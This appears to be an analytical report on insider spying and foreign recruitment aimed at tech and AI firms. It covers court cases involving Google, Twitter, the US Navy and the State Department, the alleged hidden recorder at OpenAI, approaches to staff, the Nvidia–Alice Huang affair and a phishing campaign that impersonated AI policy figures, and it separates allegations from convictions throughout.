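From 2013 to 2015, Abouammo managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East from its San Francisco headquarters. He helped well-known people in the region use the service, and his job gave him access to users' account details. A Saudi official who worked for Mohammed bin Salman, now the crown prince, cultivated him and met him in London in late 2014.

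Abouammo needed no special equipment for the theft. He used Twitter's internal tools to look up personal details of people who criticised the Saudi government, including the email address and phone number behind a prominent anonymous account. Such details are short enough to send in a text message, and to a government trying to unmask a critic they may be more valuable than thousands of pages of engineering documents. The official gave him a luxury watch and sent at least $200,000 to a bank account in Lebanon.

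Prosecutors allege that a second Twitter employee, the engineer Ali Alzabarah, looked at the data of more than 6,000 users in 2015 on behalf of the same official. The New York Times reported in 2018 that Western intelligence officials had warned Twitter that the Saudis were grooming him. Twitter suspended him in December 2015. He flew to Saudi Arabia the next day and has never stood trial.

The FBI did not question Abouammo until October 2018, more than three years after he left the company. When agents came to his home in Seattle, he said the money was for consulting work and gave them an invoice he had created during their visit.

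In 2022 a jury convicted Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as a Saudi agent, fraud, money laundering and falsifying a record, and a judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison. An appeals court upheld the convictions in 2024 but told the judge to reconsider the sentence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court to Hear Ex-Twitter Employee’s Saudi Spying Case* (2025). In June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction for falsifying a record, which concerned a false invoice. Abouammo had made the invoice in Seattle, so prosecutors should not have tried him for it in California just because the investigators worked there, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026). The ruling did not dispute his conviction for acting as a Saudi agent.

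### The Google processor case

In February 2026 prosecutors charged three engineers, all Iranian nationals living in San Jose, over secrets from Google and other technology companies. As far as the public record shows, none has been convicted, so everything that follows is an allegation.

Samaneh Ghandali was a hardware engineer at Google, and her sister Soroor was an intern there. Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi, worked for another chip company and had applied unsuccessfully to Google several times. The secrets concerned the Tensor processor in Google's Pixel phones, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026). The Tensor is not one of the TPUs that Ding worked on.

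Prosecutors allege that the sisters sent Google files to messaging-platform channels named after the three defendants, and that they and Khosravi then copied the files to personal devices and to work computers at their other employers. The Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* mentions no recruiter or payment.

Google's security systems detected Samaneh Ghandali's activity in August 2023, and the company revoked her access. Like Ding, she signed a statement denying that she had shared anything. She and her husband then searched the web for how to delete messages and how long phone companies keep them. They also switched to photographing screens, and over the following months they photographed hundreds that showed material from Google and from Khosravi's employer. On the night before the couple flew to Iran in December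 2023, she took about 24 pictures of his work screen with her phone. The pictures were opened on one of her devices while they were in Iran.

Software can record that someone opened a document or sent it somewhere, but photographing it with a phone leaves no trace on the company's network. If the allegations are true, Google's alarm worked, but it led the couple to switch to taking photographs, which no alarm would have caught.

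Prosecutors have charged the three with theft, conspiracy and obstruction, but not with economic espionage, and have not publicly alleged that the Iranian government received the files. Carrying files to Iran does not prove that someone gave them to the government, because an engineer who only wanted to look at stolen work on holiday would leave the same traces as one who planned to hand it over.

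### Jinchao Wei and Michael Schena

Wei and Schena had handlers, and their cases show how a foreign intelligence service uses consumer technology when it is in charge.

Wei was a machinist's mate on the USS Essex, an amphibious assault ship based in San Diego, with a security clearance and access to information about its weapons and propulsion. In February 2022 a man who said he was a naval enthusiast working for a Chinese state shipbuilder contacted him on social media and offered him $500 to report daily which ships were in port. Eight days later, Wei told a friend in the Navy that this was obviously espionage. The friend advised him to delete the contact. The next day Wei moved the conversation to an encrypted app he thought was safer and began working for the man.

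Over 18 months, Wei sent his handler photographs, ship locations and about 60 technical manuals taken from restricted Navy computers. The two used several encrypted apps, deleted messages and accounts, and exchanged files through online drops that disappeared after 72 hours. The handler also gave Wei a new phone and computer. Wei received more than $12,000 through an online payment service and sent handwritten receipts to get the money.

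The FBI arrested Wei in August 2023. A jury convicted him of espionage and other crimes two years later, and in January 2026 a judge sentenced him to 200 months, or almost 17 years. The evidence included his messages with the Chinese officer and the officer's identity documents, according to the Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to 200 Months for Spying for China*. Prosecutors rarely get this much evidence. Wei had recently taken a Navy course on spotting recruitment attempts, and he apparently recognised this one but did not report it.

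Schena had a Top Secret clearance at the State Department. In April 2022 he began selling information to people he had met online. Two of them said they worked for international consulting companies, but he came to believe they were working for China. In August 2024 he met someone at a hotel in Peru who gave him $10,000 and a phone for receiving tasks and sending material. In October, Schena used the phone at his desk to photograph and send at least four documents classified as secret.

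In February 2025 a surveillance camera recorded Schena photographing seven more documents. The FBI seized the phone at his home the same day, before he could send the pictures, so investigators had probably been watching him already. He had earned between $13,000 and $37,000 in total and told the FBI "I'm a traitor", as AP's *Virginia man gets 4 years for sending national defense information* (2025) reports. He was sentenced to four years in prison.

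A handler who gives an insider a separate phone keeps the tasks and pictures off devices that an employer might inspect, and the phone looks ordinary to a visitor who sees it on a desk. But if the FBI gets the phone, it may find a record of the whole operation in one place. The phone in this case held the undelivered documents and was itself evidence of the arrangement.

### The five cases side by side

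| | Ding, Google | Abouammo, Twitter | Google processor case (alleged) | Wei, US Navy | Schena, State Department |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Documents on AI chips and data centres | Users' account details | Documents on phone processors | Ship manuals on restricted computers | Classified documents |
| Recruitment | Ordinary job recruiter; no known handler | Saudi official | None alleged | Chinese officer on social media | Supposed consultants online |
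| Device or account | Notes program and personal cloud account | Twitter's internal tools | Messaging platform, personal devices, photographs of screens | Encrypted apps; phone and computer from handler | Phone from handler, used as a camera |
| Payment | None shown for the files; job, shares and investment in prospect | Watch and at least $200,000 | None alleged | Over $12,000 | $13,000 to $37,000 |
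| Time from first known act to discovery | 19 months | Almost 4 years | Start date not public | About 18 months | Up to 34 months |
| How it came out | Outside tip about his start-up | Investigation that followed a warning about a colleague | Google's security systems | Not explained in the sentencing announcement | Surveillance camera; earlier suspicion likely |
| Outcome | Theft convictions, 1 year minus a day; espionage counts overturned; appealing | Spying conviction stands; false-invoice conviction overturned; 42 months, which an appeals court sent back for review | Charged February 2026 | 200 months | 48 months |

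### What recurs

The insiders in these cases used only devices sold in shops, and none of them hid a device in a room, which prosecutors say Alfozan did at OpenAI. WeChat, Apple Notes, PDF files and phone cameras were already part of the insiders' working day, so a security team cannot treat every use of them as suspicious. Even the phones and the computer that the handlers supplied were useful mainly because they looked like anyone else's. An AI company could ban notes programs and phones, but its engineers would have a hard time working without notes programs and would resent losing their phones.

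The amounts of money were small in the two Chinese government cases. A well-paid AI researcher can earn in a fortnight what Wei got in a year and a half, so someone trying to recruit one would need to offer much more money, or something else. Ding was drawn to a Chinese start-up by the chance of a prominent role, which Google was not offering him. A state that wanted a researcher's help could arrange a job like that without mentioning espionage, and the researcher might not realise who was behind it.

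In every case where the dates are known, well over a year passed between the first known act and its discovery. AI secrets age quickly, so much of what Ding took was probably becoming outdated by the time Google found out, though chip designs stay useful longer than models. Late discovery harms the owner less if the thief takes weights that will soon be obsolete than if the thief regularly passes on new insights.

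People did more than alarms to end the thefts. Ding's own publicity gave him away when someone outside Google saw or heard of his pitch. Intelligence officials warned Twitter about Alzabarah. Cameras recorded Schena holding a phone up to his screen. In the processor case, however, Google's systems caught the transfers. They also caught Ding's last batch of files, but the investigator accepted his explanation. That was a failure of judgment, since a search of his older uploads would have exposed him three weeks earlier. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that Google's work on the insider threat had been "horrific". This seems harsh for the technical side, given the method Ding used, but fair for the decision to close the inquiry and for the badge.

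Five cases are too few for a reliable count, and it is not clear what first alerted investigators to Wei. Still, several people had reason to be suspicious. Wei's friend knew that a foreign officer was recruiting him. The intern knew that Ding wasn't in the building, though perhaps not that he was in Beijing. Either could have raised a concern only by reporting a colleague, and people are reluctant to do that over what might be nothing.

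Wei's sentence was about 17 times as long as Ding's, and the harm done explains only part of the difference. Wei sold manuals for military ships to an intelligence officer, so prosecutors could charge him with traditional espionage, a much more serious offence than stealing trade secrets. Ding took the designs behind some of the most advanced AI computers in the world and got a year. Trade secret theft can lead to a longer sentence. Chenguang Gong, an engineer who took over 3,600 files from a research company near Los Angeles, some of them on detecting missile launches, got 46 months after pleading guilty to a single count, according to the Department of Justice. But Ding's sentence is the nearest precedent for an insider at an AI company who leaves no evidence of a link to a state, and it will not deter many people.

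### Why caught spies are a biased sample

A case reaches a courtroom only if somebody notices something suspicious, the employer tells the authorities, the suspect can still be arrested, and prosecutors can prove the crime without exposing their sources. Careful spies escape prosecution at each of these steps, so the people in the table are unusually careless. Ding announced his plans on stage, Wei wrote receipts, and Schena photographed secrets in view of a camera. An insider who memorised a few training techniques and described them to a handler on a family visit would have left no such evidence.

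Other cases never reach trial because the suspect leaves the country. Alzabarah flew home the day after his suspension, and Ding was one day away from flying home himself. If Ding had caught his plane, the public would know of an indictment at most, with no trial to test the evidence.

The bias also leads court records to under-represent the successes of technical monitoring. When an alarm catches someone on the first day, the company may well dismiss the person quietly and never call the FBI. Ding's case nearly stayed out of court too. Without the outside tip, Google's file on him would have recorded only a minor policy breach and a signed promise to delete 66 files.

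It is less clear whether the table's times to discovery are too short or too long. Spies who are never caught can go on for longer than any in the table, which suggests that 19 or 34 months is too short. But the table may leave out many brief thefts, if employers settle them privately and prosecutors concentrate on the large ones. In counterintelligence cases, the arrest may also come months after discovery, because the FBI may watch a suspect to identify the handler.

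Finally, the sample depends on where investigators look. American agencies have put great effort into Chinese cases, which helps explain why many of the defendants have ties to China, and the failed prosecution of Anming Hu shows that this effort has also produced false suspects. Spies for a friendly government, or for one that nobody suspects, are less likely to be prosecuted. The Twitter case shows that friendly governments do recruit insiders, since Saudi Arabia was a close American partner when its official recruited Abouammo. The sample also contains almost nothing about American spying on Chinese laboratories, because any trials would take place in China, mostly behind closed doors.

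## What is known about the recording device found at OpenAI?

Prosecutors have said much more about what they think Alfozan did at OpenAI than about why. He has pleaded not guilty to one charge of intercepting private conversations, and no court has found that he worked for a government. Almost everything known about the case comes from prosecutors' filings, which have not been tested at trial.

### From hiring to arrest

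Alfozan is 35 and had lived in the United States for about 15 years. He studied computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, became a permanent resident in 2020 and later applied for citizenship. OpenAI hired him in July 2025 as a lead engineer on its product team. He had spoken of one day going back to work in the Saudi technology industry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026).

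Prosecutors trace the preparations to late summer 2026. They allege that between 17 August and 16 September, Alfozan asked an AI productivity tool where outside partners usually met OpenAI's staff and which meetings were scheduled in a particular room that day, according to *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*, an account of the complaint by the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat. From 24 to 30 September, someone used his wife's chatbot account to ask about building and operating an audio recorder.

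Someone installed the recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco on about 28 September. OpenAI's staff found it on 30 September, plugged into the back of the television, during a routine sweep for hidden devices, according to India TV's *Saudi man planted recording device at OpenAI HQ in US*. The thumb-sized board had a microphone, a memory card and a detachable camera sensor. OpenAI called it sophisticated because it encrypted its recordings, let someone monitor the sound and seemed designed to avoid detection. The hardware is cheap and anyone can order it, so the sophistication must lie in the software, which a capable engineer could write without help from a state.

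After the discovery, OpenAI put a camera in the room, and on 5 October it filmed Alfozan coming in and apparently looking behind the television. He left a bag in another room the same day. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarises the prosecutors' announcement, security staff opened the bag and found his wallet, his ID and a second recorder similar to the first. Prosecutors say he later collected the bag from lost property and reported some items missing, but did not mention the recorder. He would probably have asked for it back if he had thought it was harmless.

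The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, according to the Justice Department's announcement, and OpenAI fired him the same day. The National dates the arrest to 8 October.

News reports also disagree about what the cameras filmed. In September, cameras elsewhere in the office recorded Alfozan near the conference room, which he had no permission to enter. Kikar HaShabbat counts eight occasions, while the Associated Press report in The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) gives nearly a dozen. The room had no camera when the device was planted, so no known footage shows anyone planting it. The widely printed picture of Alfozan behind the television was taken on 5 October. A caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) describes him as planting a recorder, but OpenAI had found the one in that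 room five days earlier. The caption in Gioino (2026), *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*, describes him as trying to retrieve it, which is a reasonable guess, although the picture shows only a man looking behind a television.

### How OpenAI traced the device

OpenAI said it identified the employee who planted the device by using its own models to understand the device and where it came from. It has not explained what the models did, and Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company* points out that it has not claimed they identified him without human help. Security staff could not read the encrypted recordings, so the models presumably worked on something else, such as the software, the hardware or company records.

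Adam Pilton, a cybersecurity adviser quoted in Cybernews' *OpenAI claims its AI busted a spying employee*, thinks people did the key investigative work and OpenAI had a marketing reason to credit its AI. He suggests stored chatbot conversations may have been the more useful evidence. If the chatbot was ChatGPT, OpenAI could have searched its own records, but nobody has publicly confirmed which chatbot it was.

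The chatbot history is the best evidence connecting the device to Alfozan's household. According to Tom's Guide, the questions included the hardware address of the recorder found at OpenAI, which is unique to that device. The account was his wife's, and the history does not prove who was typing. But investigators also searched his home and phone and found similar electronic components, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, a summary of Fortune's reporting. His iPhone also had photographs of another recorder and of televisions elsewhere in OpenAI's offices. Prosecutors think he may have been preparing to plant more devices.

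His first lawyer, William Pernik, said he wanted to establish what had happened, who was responsible and what the reasons might be. If the evidence holds up, the defence will probably find it easier to argue about the reasons than about who was responsible.

### One charge and a long argument over bail

When the Justice Department announced the arrest on 13 October, senior officials described the case as a matter of national security, and Attorney General Todd Blanche spoke of an alleged attempt to steal sensitive communications. The indictment of 27 October was much narrower, charging Alfozan with interception but not with economic espionage or the theft of trade secrets, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026).

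Much of the evidence has come out in the argument over whether the former OpenAI engineer should be jailed until his trial. On 19 October Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ruled that he should, because he posed a significant flight risk. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to pay whatever bail the court set. Holcman (2026) reports in *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* that Tse asked whether the offer would hold even for $10 million and said it seemed like a blank cheque.

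In November, Vince Chhabria, the district judge who had presided over Ding's trial, said at a hearing that he was concerned about keeping Alfozan in custody unless the government disclosed evidence for a more serious charge. Prosecutors then acknowledged that they knew of no evidence of spying or theft. Alfozan's new lawyer, David Rizk, cited this acknowledgment in a motion for his release. Prosecutors replied that Rizk had assumed, without support, that their investigation was complete, according to a CNBC report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

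On 24 November Tse agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond. Alfozan had to put up half, and three long-time friends guaranteed the rest. He must wear a GPS monitor, keep a curfew and stay in the Northern District of California, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. The headline comes from Tse's remark that "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now". Tse was deciding on bail with only an interception charge before him, so the remark does not clear Alfozan of spying.

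The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release. They argued that Alfozan had as little reason to stay for trial as when Tse first jailed him, and pointed to his extensive communications with Saudi officials. The court was due to hear the request on 3 December, but there seems to be no public report of the outcome. The trial is set for 20 January 2027, and the defence plans to ask for a delay.

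### The recordings on his computer

Prosecutors disclosed their most important evidence on 23 November, the day before Tse released Alfozan. They had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including recordings of dozens of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, according to the Bloomberg report in The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). Many included discussions of what prosecutors said may be trade secrets. Alfozan appeared to have sorted the files by date and renamed them by content. He had AI-generated transcripts of some, and seemed to have uploaded at least some recordings to Dropbox. His phone also held a photograph of what looked like a confidential term sheet (a summary of a deal's main terms) for a "strategic partnership" between OpenAI and another company.

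The device was in the conference room for only about two days at the end of September, and the chatbot questions about recorders began on 24 September. Unless Alfozan had earlier devices, he must have recorded the first weeks' meetings some other way, perhaps with a phone or laptop in meetings he attended. Federal law generally lets people record conversations they take part in, unless they do it in order to commit another offence. California requires everyone's consent, but breaking that rule is a state crime, and his charge is federal. Prosecutors call the recordings secret, but the published extracts from their filing do not specify which meetings he was entitled to attend.

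A prosecutor told the court that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, according to The Times of Israel. If only dozens of these come from OpenAI, most are either unrelated to his job or not yet identified. Someone who records that much may do it out of habit, and AI transcription has made such an archive easy to keep and search. But a habit of recording his own meetings would not explain why a device was in a room he was not allowed to enter.

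None of this contradicts OpenAI's October statement that it had no indication of Alfozan improperly accessing or taking model weights, source code or customer data. Recordings and a photographed term sheet are outside those categories. Prosecutors say the meetings he recorded were partly about OpenAI's partnerships and capabilities.

### The Saudi contacts

In a filing on 18 October, prosecutors wrote that Alfozan had been in frequent WhatsApp contact during 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family, whom they did not name. The royal told him about a new Saudi AI programme, tried several times to recruit him for it and asked when he would leave OpenAI. In May 2026 the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and Alfozan replied "100", meaning that he agreed. He added that he would not leave until his stock had vested, according to CBS reporting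 relayed in Freedom Bunker's *‘Once He Leaves, The Case Is Over’* (2026). Prosecutors did not allege in the filing that the royal had asked him to record or steal anything.

The messages read more like a job offer than instructions to a spy, since a handler usually wants an insider to stay where the secrets are, and the royal kept asking Alfozan to leave. A state can still get an engineer's knowledge by hiring him, and the royal may not have been Alfozan's only contact. Prosecutors wrote in November that Alfozan had frequently communicated with various people affiliated with the Saudi government while he was making the recordings. Those communications are hard to interpret without their content, because a Saudi engineer who hoped to work in his country's state-backed AI industry would have had such contacts anyway.

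His searches at OpenAI are more suggestive. Prosecutors say he looked for OpenAI's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and the state-backed company Humain, and opened a folder called "Saudi Gov Docs". Both bodies could have used such information in negotiations. Humain had also invested $3 billion in a competitor, Elon Musk's xAI, shortly before Musk's company SpaceX acquired it, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. But an engineer thinking of joining the Saudi AI programme would also be curious about what his possible future employer was discussing with his current one. It would help to know whether he searched as much for OpenAI's dealings with other governments.

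Alfozan had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October, three days after his arrest, and planned to travel with his wife and son. His wife and son left on 10 October, on tickets that prosecutors say a Saudi military official paid for. The United States and Saudi Arabia have no extradition treaty, and prosecutors reminded the court of Ali Alzabarah, the Twitter engineer who flew home before anyone could charge him. The defence answered that the trip was for family and immigration reasons and that Alfozan had an interview for US citizenship on 6 November. The trip looks like an escape if he bought the ticket after 5 October, when he lost the bag with the second recorder, but more like a family visit if he booked it in the summer.

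The consulate's offer to pay Alfozan's bail is not strong evidence that he was a spy, because Saudi diplomats have done the same for citizens accused of ordinary crimes. A consulate paid $100,000 to bail out Abdulrahman Noorah, a student in Oregon charged over a fatal hit-and-run, who disappeared shortly before his trial in 2017 and went back to Saudi Arabia. His case does support Tse's fear that Alfozan would not return.

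### A state, private gain or curiosity

Prosecutors are undecided about the motive. They wrote in October that Alfozan's conduct was criminal whether he wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. Curiosity is another possible motive, since an engineer may enjoy building and testing gadgets, and an employee may want to know what the bosses are planning.

Alfozan denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia. In a filing on 20 November, the defence denied that he had "special or covert ties" to the Saudi government. It said he had cooperated with the investigation and let the authorities look at his phone, according to The Straits Times. The defence does not have to offer another motive, since prosecutors must prove their case.

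The table takes the allegations as true and asks what each would imply about the motive.

| Evidence | Explanation it favours | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about rooms, partners and meeting schedules | State tasking or private gain, over a hobbyist's interest in gadgets | Whether he was only a nosy employee |
| Recorder in the executive room, a second in his bag, photographs of other televisions | State tasking or private gain, because he seems to have planned to continue | Who would get the recordings |
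| Cheap board and questions to a chatbot | Private gain or curiosity, slightly, because a spy service could have supplied a finished device | State tasking, since a service may prefer parts that anyone can buy |
| Encryption | None | All three, since anyone hiding a recorder would want it |
| 540 recordings, of which only dozens are known to be from OpenAI | Curiosity or habit | Why he wanted the executive meetings |
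| Sorted files and AI transcripts | State tasking or private gain, slightly | Whether he was only a methodical note-taker |
| Uploads to Dropbox | None, unless somebody else opened the files | All three, since people also use Dropbox for backups |
| Photographed term sheet | Private gain or state tasking | How he got it, and which company it concerned |
| Searches about Saudi bodies | State tasking, or private gain in Saudi Arabia | Which of these it was |
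| Messages from the royal | Private gain, through a job | State tasking by somebody else |
| Flights paid for by a military official | State tasking, slightly | Whether the official was a friend or relative |
| Consulate's bail offer | None | All three |
| Access to his phone | Private gain or curiosity | State tasking through another channel |

Curiosity about electronics is the weakest explanation. It could lead someone to build a recorder, but not to ask who would be meeting in a room and then hide the recorder there. Curiosity about OpenAI's plans is a better explanation, because Alfozan was waiting for his stock to vest and had an offer elsewhere. But it is harder to see why he would photograph a partnership document and carefully catalogue dozens of meetings just to satisfy that curiosity.

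Private gain fits more of the evidence. India TV reports that Raed Ventures, a Saudi venture capital firm, listed Alfozan as a venture partner. Advance knowledge of OpenAI's products and partnerships could help him choose investments or make him more valuable to a Saudi employer. The main difficulty with this explanation is that he would have been risking his stock and his citizenship application, and it's not obvious that the information was worth that much to him.

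Pressure or payment from a state might explain why someone would take such a risk, but prosecutors have not publicly alleged that anyone paid him, gave him tasks or supplied a separate phone. The cases of Abouammo, Wei and Schena each involved at least one of these. A well-trained agent would also have been unlikely to give investigators access to a phone that held the term sheet and photographs of other televisions.

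Prosecutors had a strong incentive to disclose any sign of a handler on 24 November, when they were about to lose the argument over bail. They disclosed none, which is moderate evidence against a state having ordered the recordings. It is not stronger evidence because the FBI may be protecting a classified source, and it takes time to review hundreds of recordings and trace who opened files in a cloud account.

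Alternatively, he may have collected the information without being asked, planning to bring it to a Saudi employer later. This would explain why he searched for Saudi meetings and stayed in touch with officials, yet seems to have had no handler. It would be theft rather than state espionage, although Saudi Arabia might have learned the same things from him. If the allegations are true, private ambition connected with Saudi Arabia seems the most likely explanation. It is possible but less likely that the Saudi government directed him. A single message from an official asking him for information about OpenAI would change this assessment.

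## How do foreign states reach AI companies from outside?

A state that has nobody inside an AI company can befriend someone who works there, trick staff into giving up their passwords, or break into the company's network. According to US agencies, Chinese AI companies also learn from American models by asking them millions of questions. Courts have tested very little of the evidence of this. Most of it comes from security firms, unnamed officials and the AI companies themselves, who all choose what to disclose.

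### Friendly strangers and paid consultants

Intelligence officers search social media for a target's weaknesses before approaching them, says Mark Trott, who worked on counterintelligence at the FBI's San Francisco office for more than ten years. Some hire private detectives to learn the target's routine so that they can arrange a meeting that looks like chance, according to World Journal's *矽谷籠罩間諜陰霾 AI大廠發出警告*, a Chinese-language account of San Francisco Standard reporting. They often aim to draw out sensitive facts in ordinary conversation without the target noticing, a technique called elicitation.

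Early in 2026 a woman approached an engineer from Google's AI division at a New York gym. She said she came from a town near his hometown in California and shared his passion for climbing. He turned down a dinner invitation, and the next day he met her again near his hotel. He reported her to Google's security team, which later told him that she was very probably a spy. The story comes from a December 2026 New York Times investigation based on court documents and more than 20 interviews, according to an Italian summary, Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema anche per Google*.

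It is unclear what else Google knew about her, or which government it thought she worked for. Anyone can find a stranger's home town and hobby online, and people also do this for romantic reasons. The second meeting is harder to explain innocently, but two coincidences are weak evidence on their own.

A member of the same team told the newspaper that suspected seduction attempts had nearly doubled in a year, and that many were aimed at the AI division. The estimate gives no totals, so it could describe a rise from five suspected attempts to ten or from 50 to 100. Companies were also warning staff about such approaches, so reports would probably have gone up even if attempts had not. A broader official count rose by only about 7 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year, when the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees companies and universities cleared for secret government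 work, identified about 2,900 foreign attempts to get sensitive information or technology from them. Both figures could be right if spies are turning to AI faster than to the rest of the defence industry.

Some of the more colourful claims have even less evidence behind them. James Mulvenon of Pamir Consulting, which advises American companies on investing in China, told The Times in 2025 that he was getting large numbers of sophisticated LinkedIn requests from attractive young Chinese women. A former counterintelligence officer described a Russian woman who married an American aerospace engineer to collect secrets for life. NDTV's *Spy Who Married A Techie* relays both accounts but names no victim who could confirm them. The story of a spy who took a child to a San Francisco playground to befriend an OpenAI employee is a scenario from OpenAI's staff training, according to Mint, and not an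 actual case.

Court records contain much better evidence of approaches that look professional, though the cases come from other industries. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, recruited engineers by inviting them to give talks. In 2017 an engineer at GE Aviation, which makes aircraft engines, accepted an invitation to lecture at a university in Nanjing and received $3,500 for his expenses and time. Xu met him there under a false name and later asked for details of the company's fan blades. By then the FBI knew and was helping the engineer answer. Belgian police arrested Xu in 2018 when he came to meet the engineer, an American jury convicted him in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years. He returned to China in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

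Fake recruiters can reach many more people. Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean who pleaded guilty in 2020 to working illegally for Chinese intelligence in the United States, advertised jobs at a fake consulting company. He received more than 400 CVs, most of them from American military and government staff with security clearances. He paid some of the Americans he met to write reports, supposedly for clients in Asia, and passed the reports to his handlers.

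AI researchers often get invitations to speak or consult, so an offer like Xu's or Yeo's would not stand out. Court cases have shown that Chinese intelligence uses such offers, but none has yet involved an offer aimed at an AI company. The public evidence that it has used them against AI companies consists mainly of security staff's suspicions.

States also threaten people. In October 2026 US authorities arrested a man for allegedly following and intimidating an employee of Palantir, a data-analysis company that supports Ukraine. Key4biz reports that investigators think he acted on the Russian government's instructions. The aim seems to have been to frighten the company's staff, and there is no sign that he was after information.

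### Jensen Huang and Megaspeed

The most prominent allegation of this kind concerns Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia. The New York Times reported on 29 October 2026, citing unnamed intelligence officials, that a Chinese spy operation had targeted him through Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who is not related to him. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. US authorities suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China in breach of export controls. CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks* reports that Megaspeed and Nvidia have denied wrongdoing.

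The Republican chairmen of the House committees on China, foreign affairs and intelligence wrote that the reports "raise significant national security concerns". They asked Jensen Huang to brief them on Nvidia's protections against espionage and on his dealings with Alice Huang, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang officially called to Congress*. Outlook India's *China Rejects Jensen Huang ‘Chinese Spy’ Allegations, Calls Claims A Smear* reports that China's foreign ministry called the spying allegation unsubstantiated and a smear. Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang and resigned in mid-November. Nvidia reinstated him less than two weeks later, after President Trump intervened.

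On 24 November, US officials told congressional staff in a classified briefing that they had no evidence that Chinese intelligence had directed Alice Huang to spy on Jensen Huang. The relationship might simply have been a romance. The officials also said that the Ministry of State Security had approached her for information and that she was in contact with it during the affair, but they had no indication that she had disclosed anything significant. They described Kang Wei, whom acquaintances call her husband, as an asset of the ministry. These details come from people familiar with the briefing who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to Hindustan Times' *No Evidence China Orchestrated Jensen Huang’s Affair, Officials Brief Congress*. The staff did not see some of the most sensitive intelligence, including a classified memo on the relationship, according to a New York Times report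 relayed in ABP Live's *China Did Not Orchestrate Jensen Huang Affair For Spying*.

Officials disagree about whether to call her a spy. Some say that passing any information to China makes her one, whatever her reasons. Others point out that Chinese business leaders often have to stay in touch with the security services. Chinese law obliges citizens to support intelligence work, so an executive in her position would probably have contact with the ministry whether or not she was working against Nvidia.

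Jensen Huang told House members on 1 December that he "did not believe [Alice Huang] was a Chinese intelligence asset or a spy". He said he did not think he had ever given her sensitive information, and that the government had never warned him about her, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says he didn’t know Alice Huang was a spy* (2026). Intelligence officials often withhold such warnings to avoid alerting the suspect. Brian Mast, who chairs the foreign affairs committee, accused Jensen Huang of "willful blindness" after the interview.

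The next day Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified that Alice Huang had asked Jensen Huang for a job in government relations in China. Representative Gregory Meeks, who described the testimony to reporters, said Jensen Huang had not mentioned the request, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today* reports that he told a Senate hearing on 3 December that she had asked after leaving Megaspeed, when the relationship was over. He also conceded that he had not told Nvidia's board about the relationship, and that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to the Associated Press' *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026).

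The most concrete account of an opportunity for spying comes from the least reliable source, the celebrity news site TMZ, which published what it says are parts of the House transcript. In them, Jensen Huang accepts that he may have fallen asleep or left the room in Shanghai while Alice Huang was near his personal devices, which held non-public information about Nvidia's business (TMZ, *Alleged Transcript Reveals Alice Huang May Have Had 'Unmonitored Access'*, 2026). Even if the transcript is genuine, it does not show that she touched the devices.

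There are no public spying charges against Alice Huang, and both Nvidia's board and US agencies are still investigating. On the public evidence, it is more likely that Chinese intelligence tried to exploit an existing relationship than that it arranged one. Exploiting a relationship takes less effort and is harder for the target to notice, because the friend or lover was not a spy when they met. China may also have gained chips from the connection rather than secrets. The Google engineer reported the woman at the gym to his company's security team, but only the board could have questioned a chief executive's judgement about his private life, and the board did not know about the relationship.

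### Emails from impostors

In July 2026 several American experts on AI policy received emails that seemed to come from Lynne Parker, a former senior official in the White House science office, or from the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker. The emails invited them to join an AI policy committee that did not exist, or to contribute to a Senate report on export controls. People who replied got a link to a fake Microsoft login window. The window passed whatever they typed to the real Microsoft service, so the login went through and the attackers could take over the session. One-time codes gave no protection because victims would type those in too. Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026) describes the method.

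The security firm Proofpoint disclosed the campaign in *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026). The firm calls the group TA419 and considers it aligned with China. In February the group had posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked a think-tank analyst for feedback on the military use of Claude, the company's AI model. The group used Anthropic's name as a lure, and there is no sign that it tried to get into Anthropic itself.

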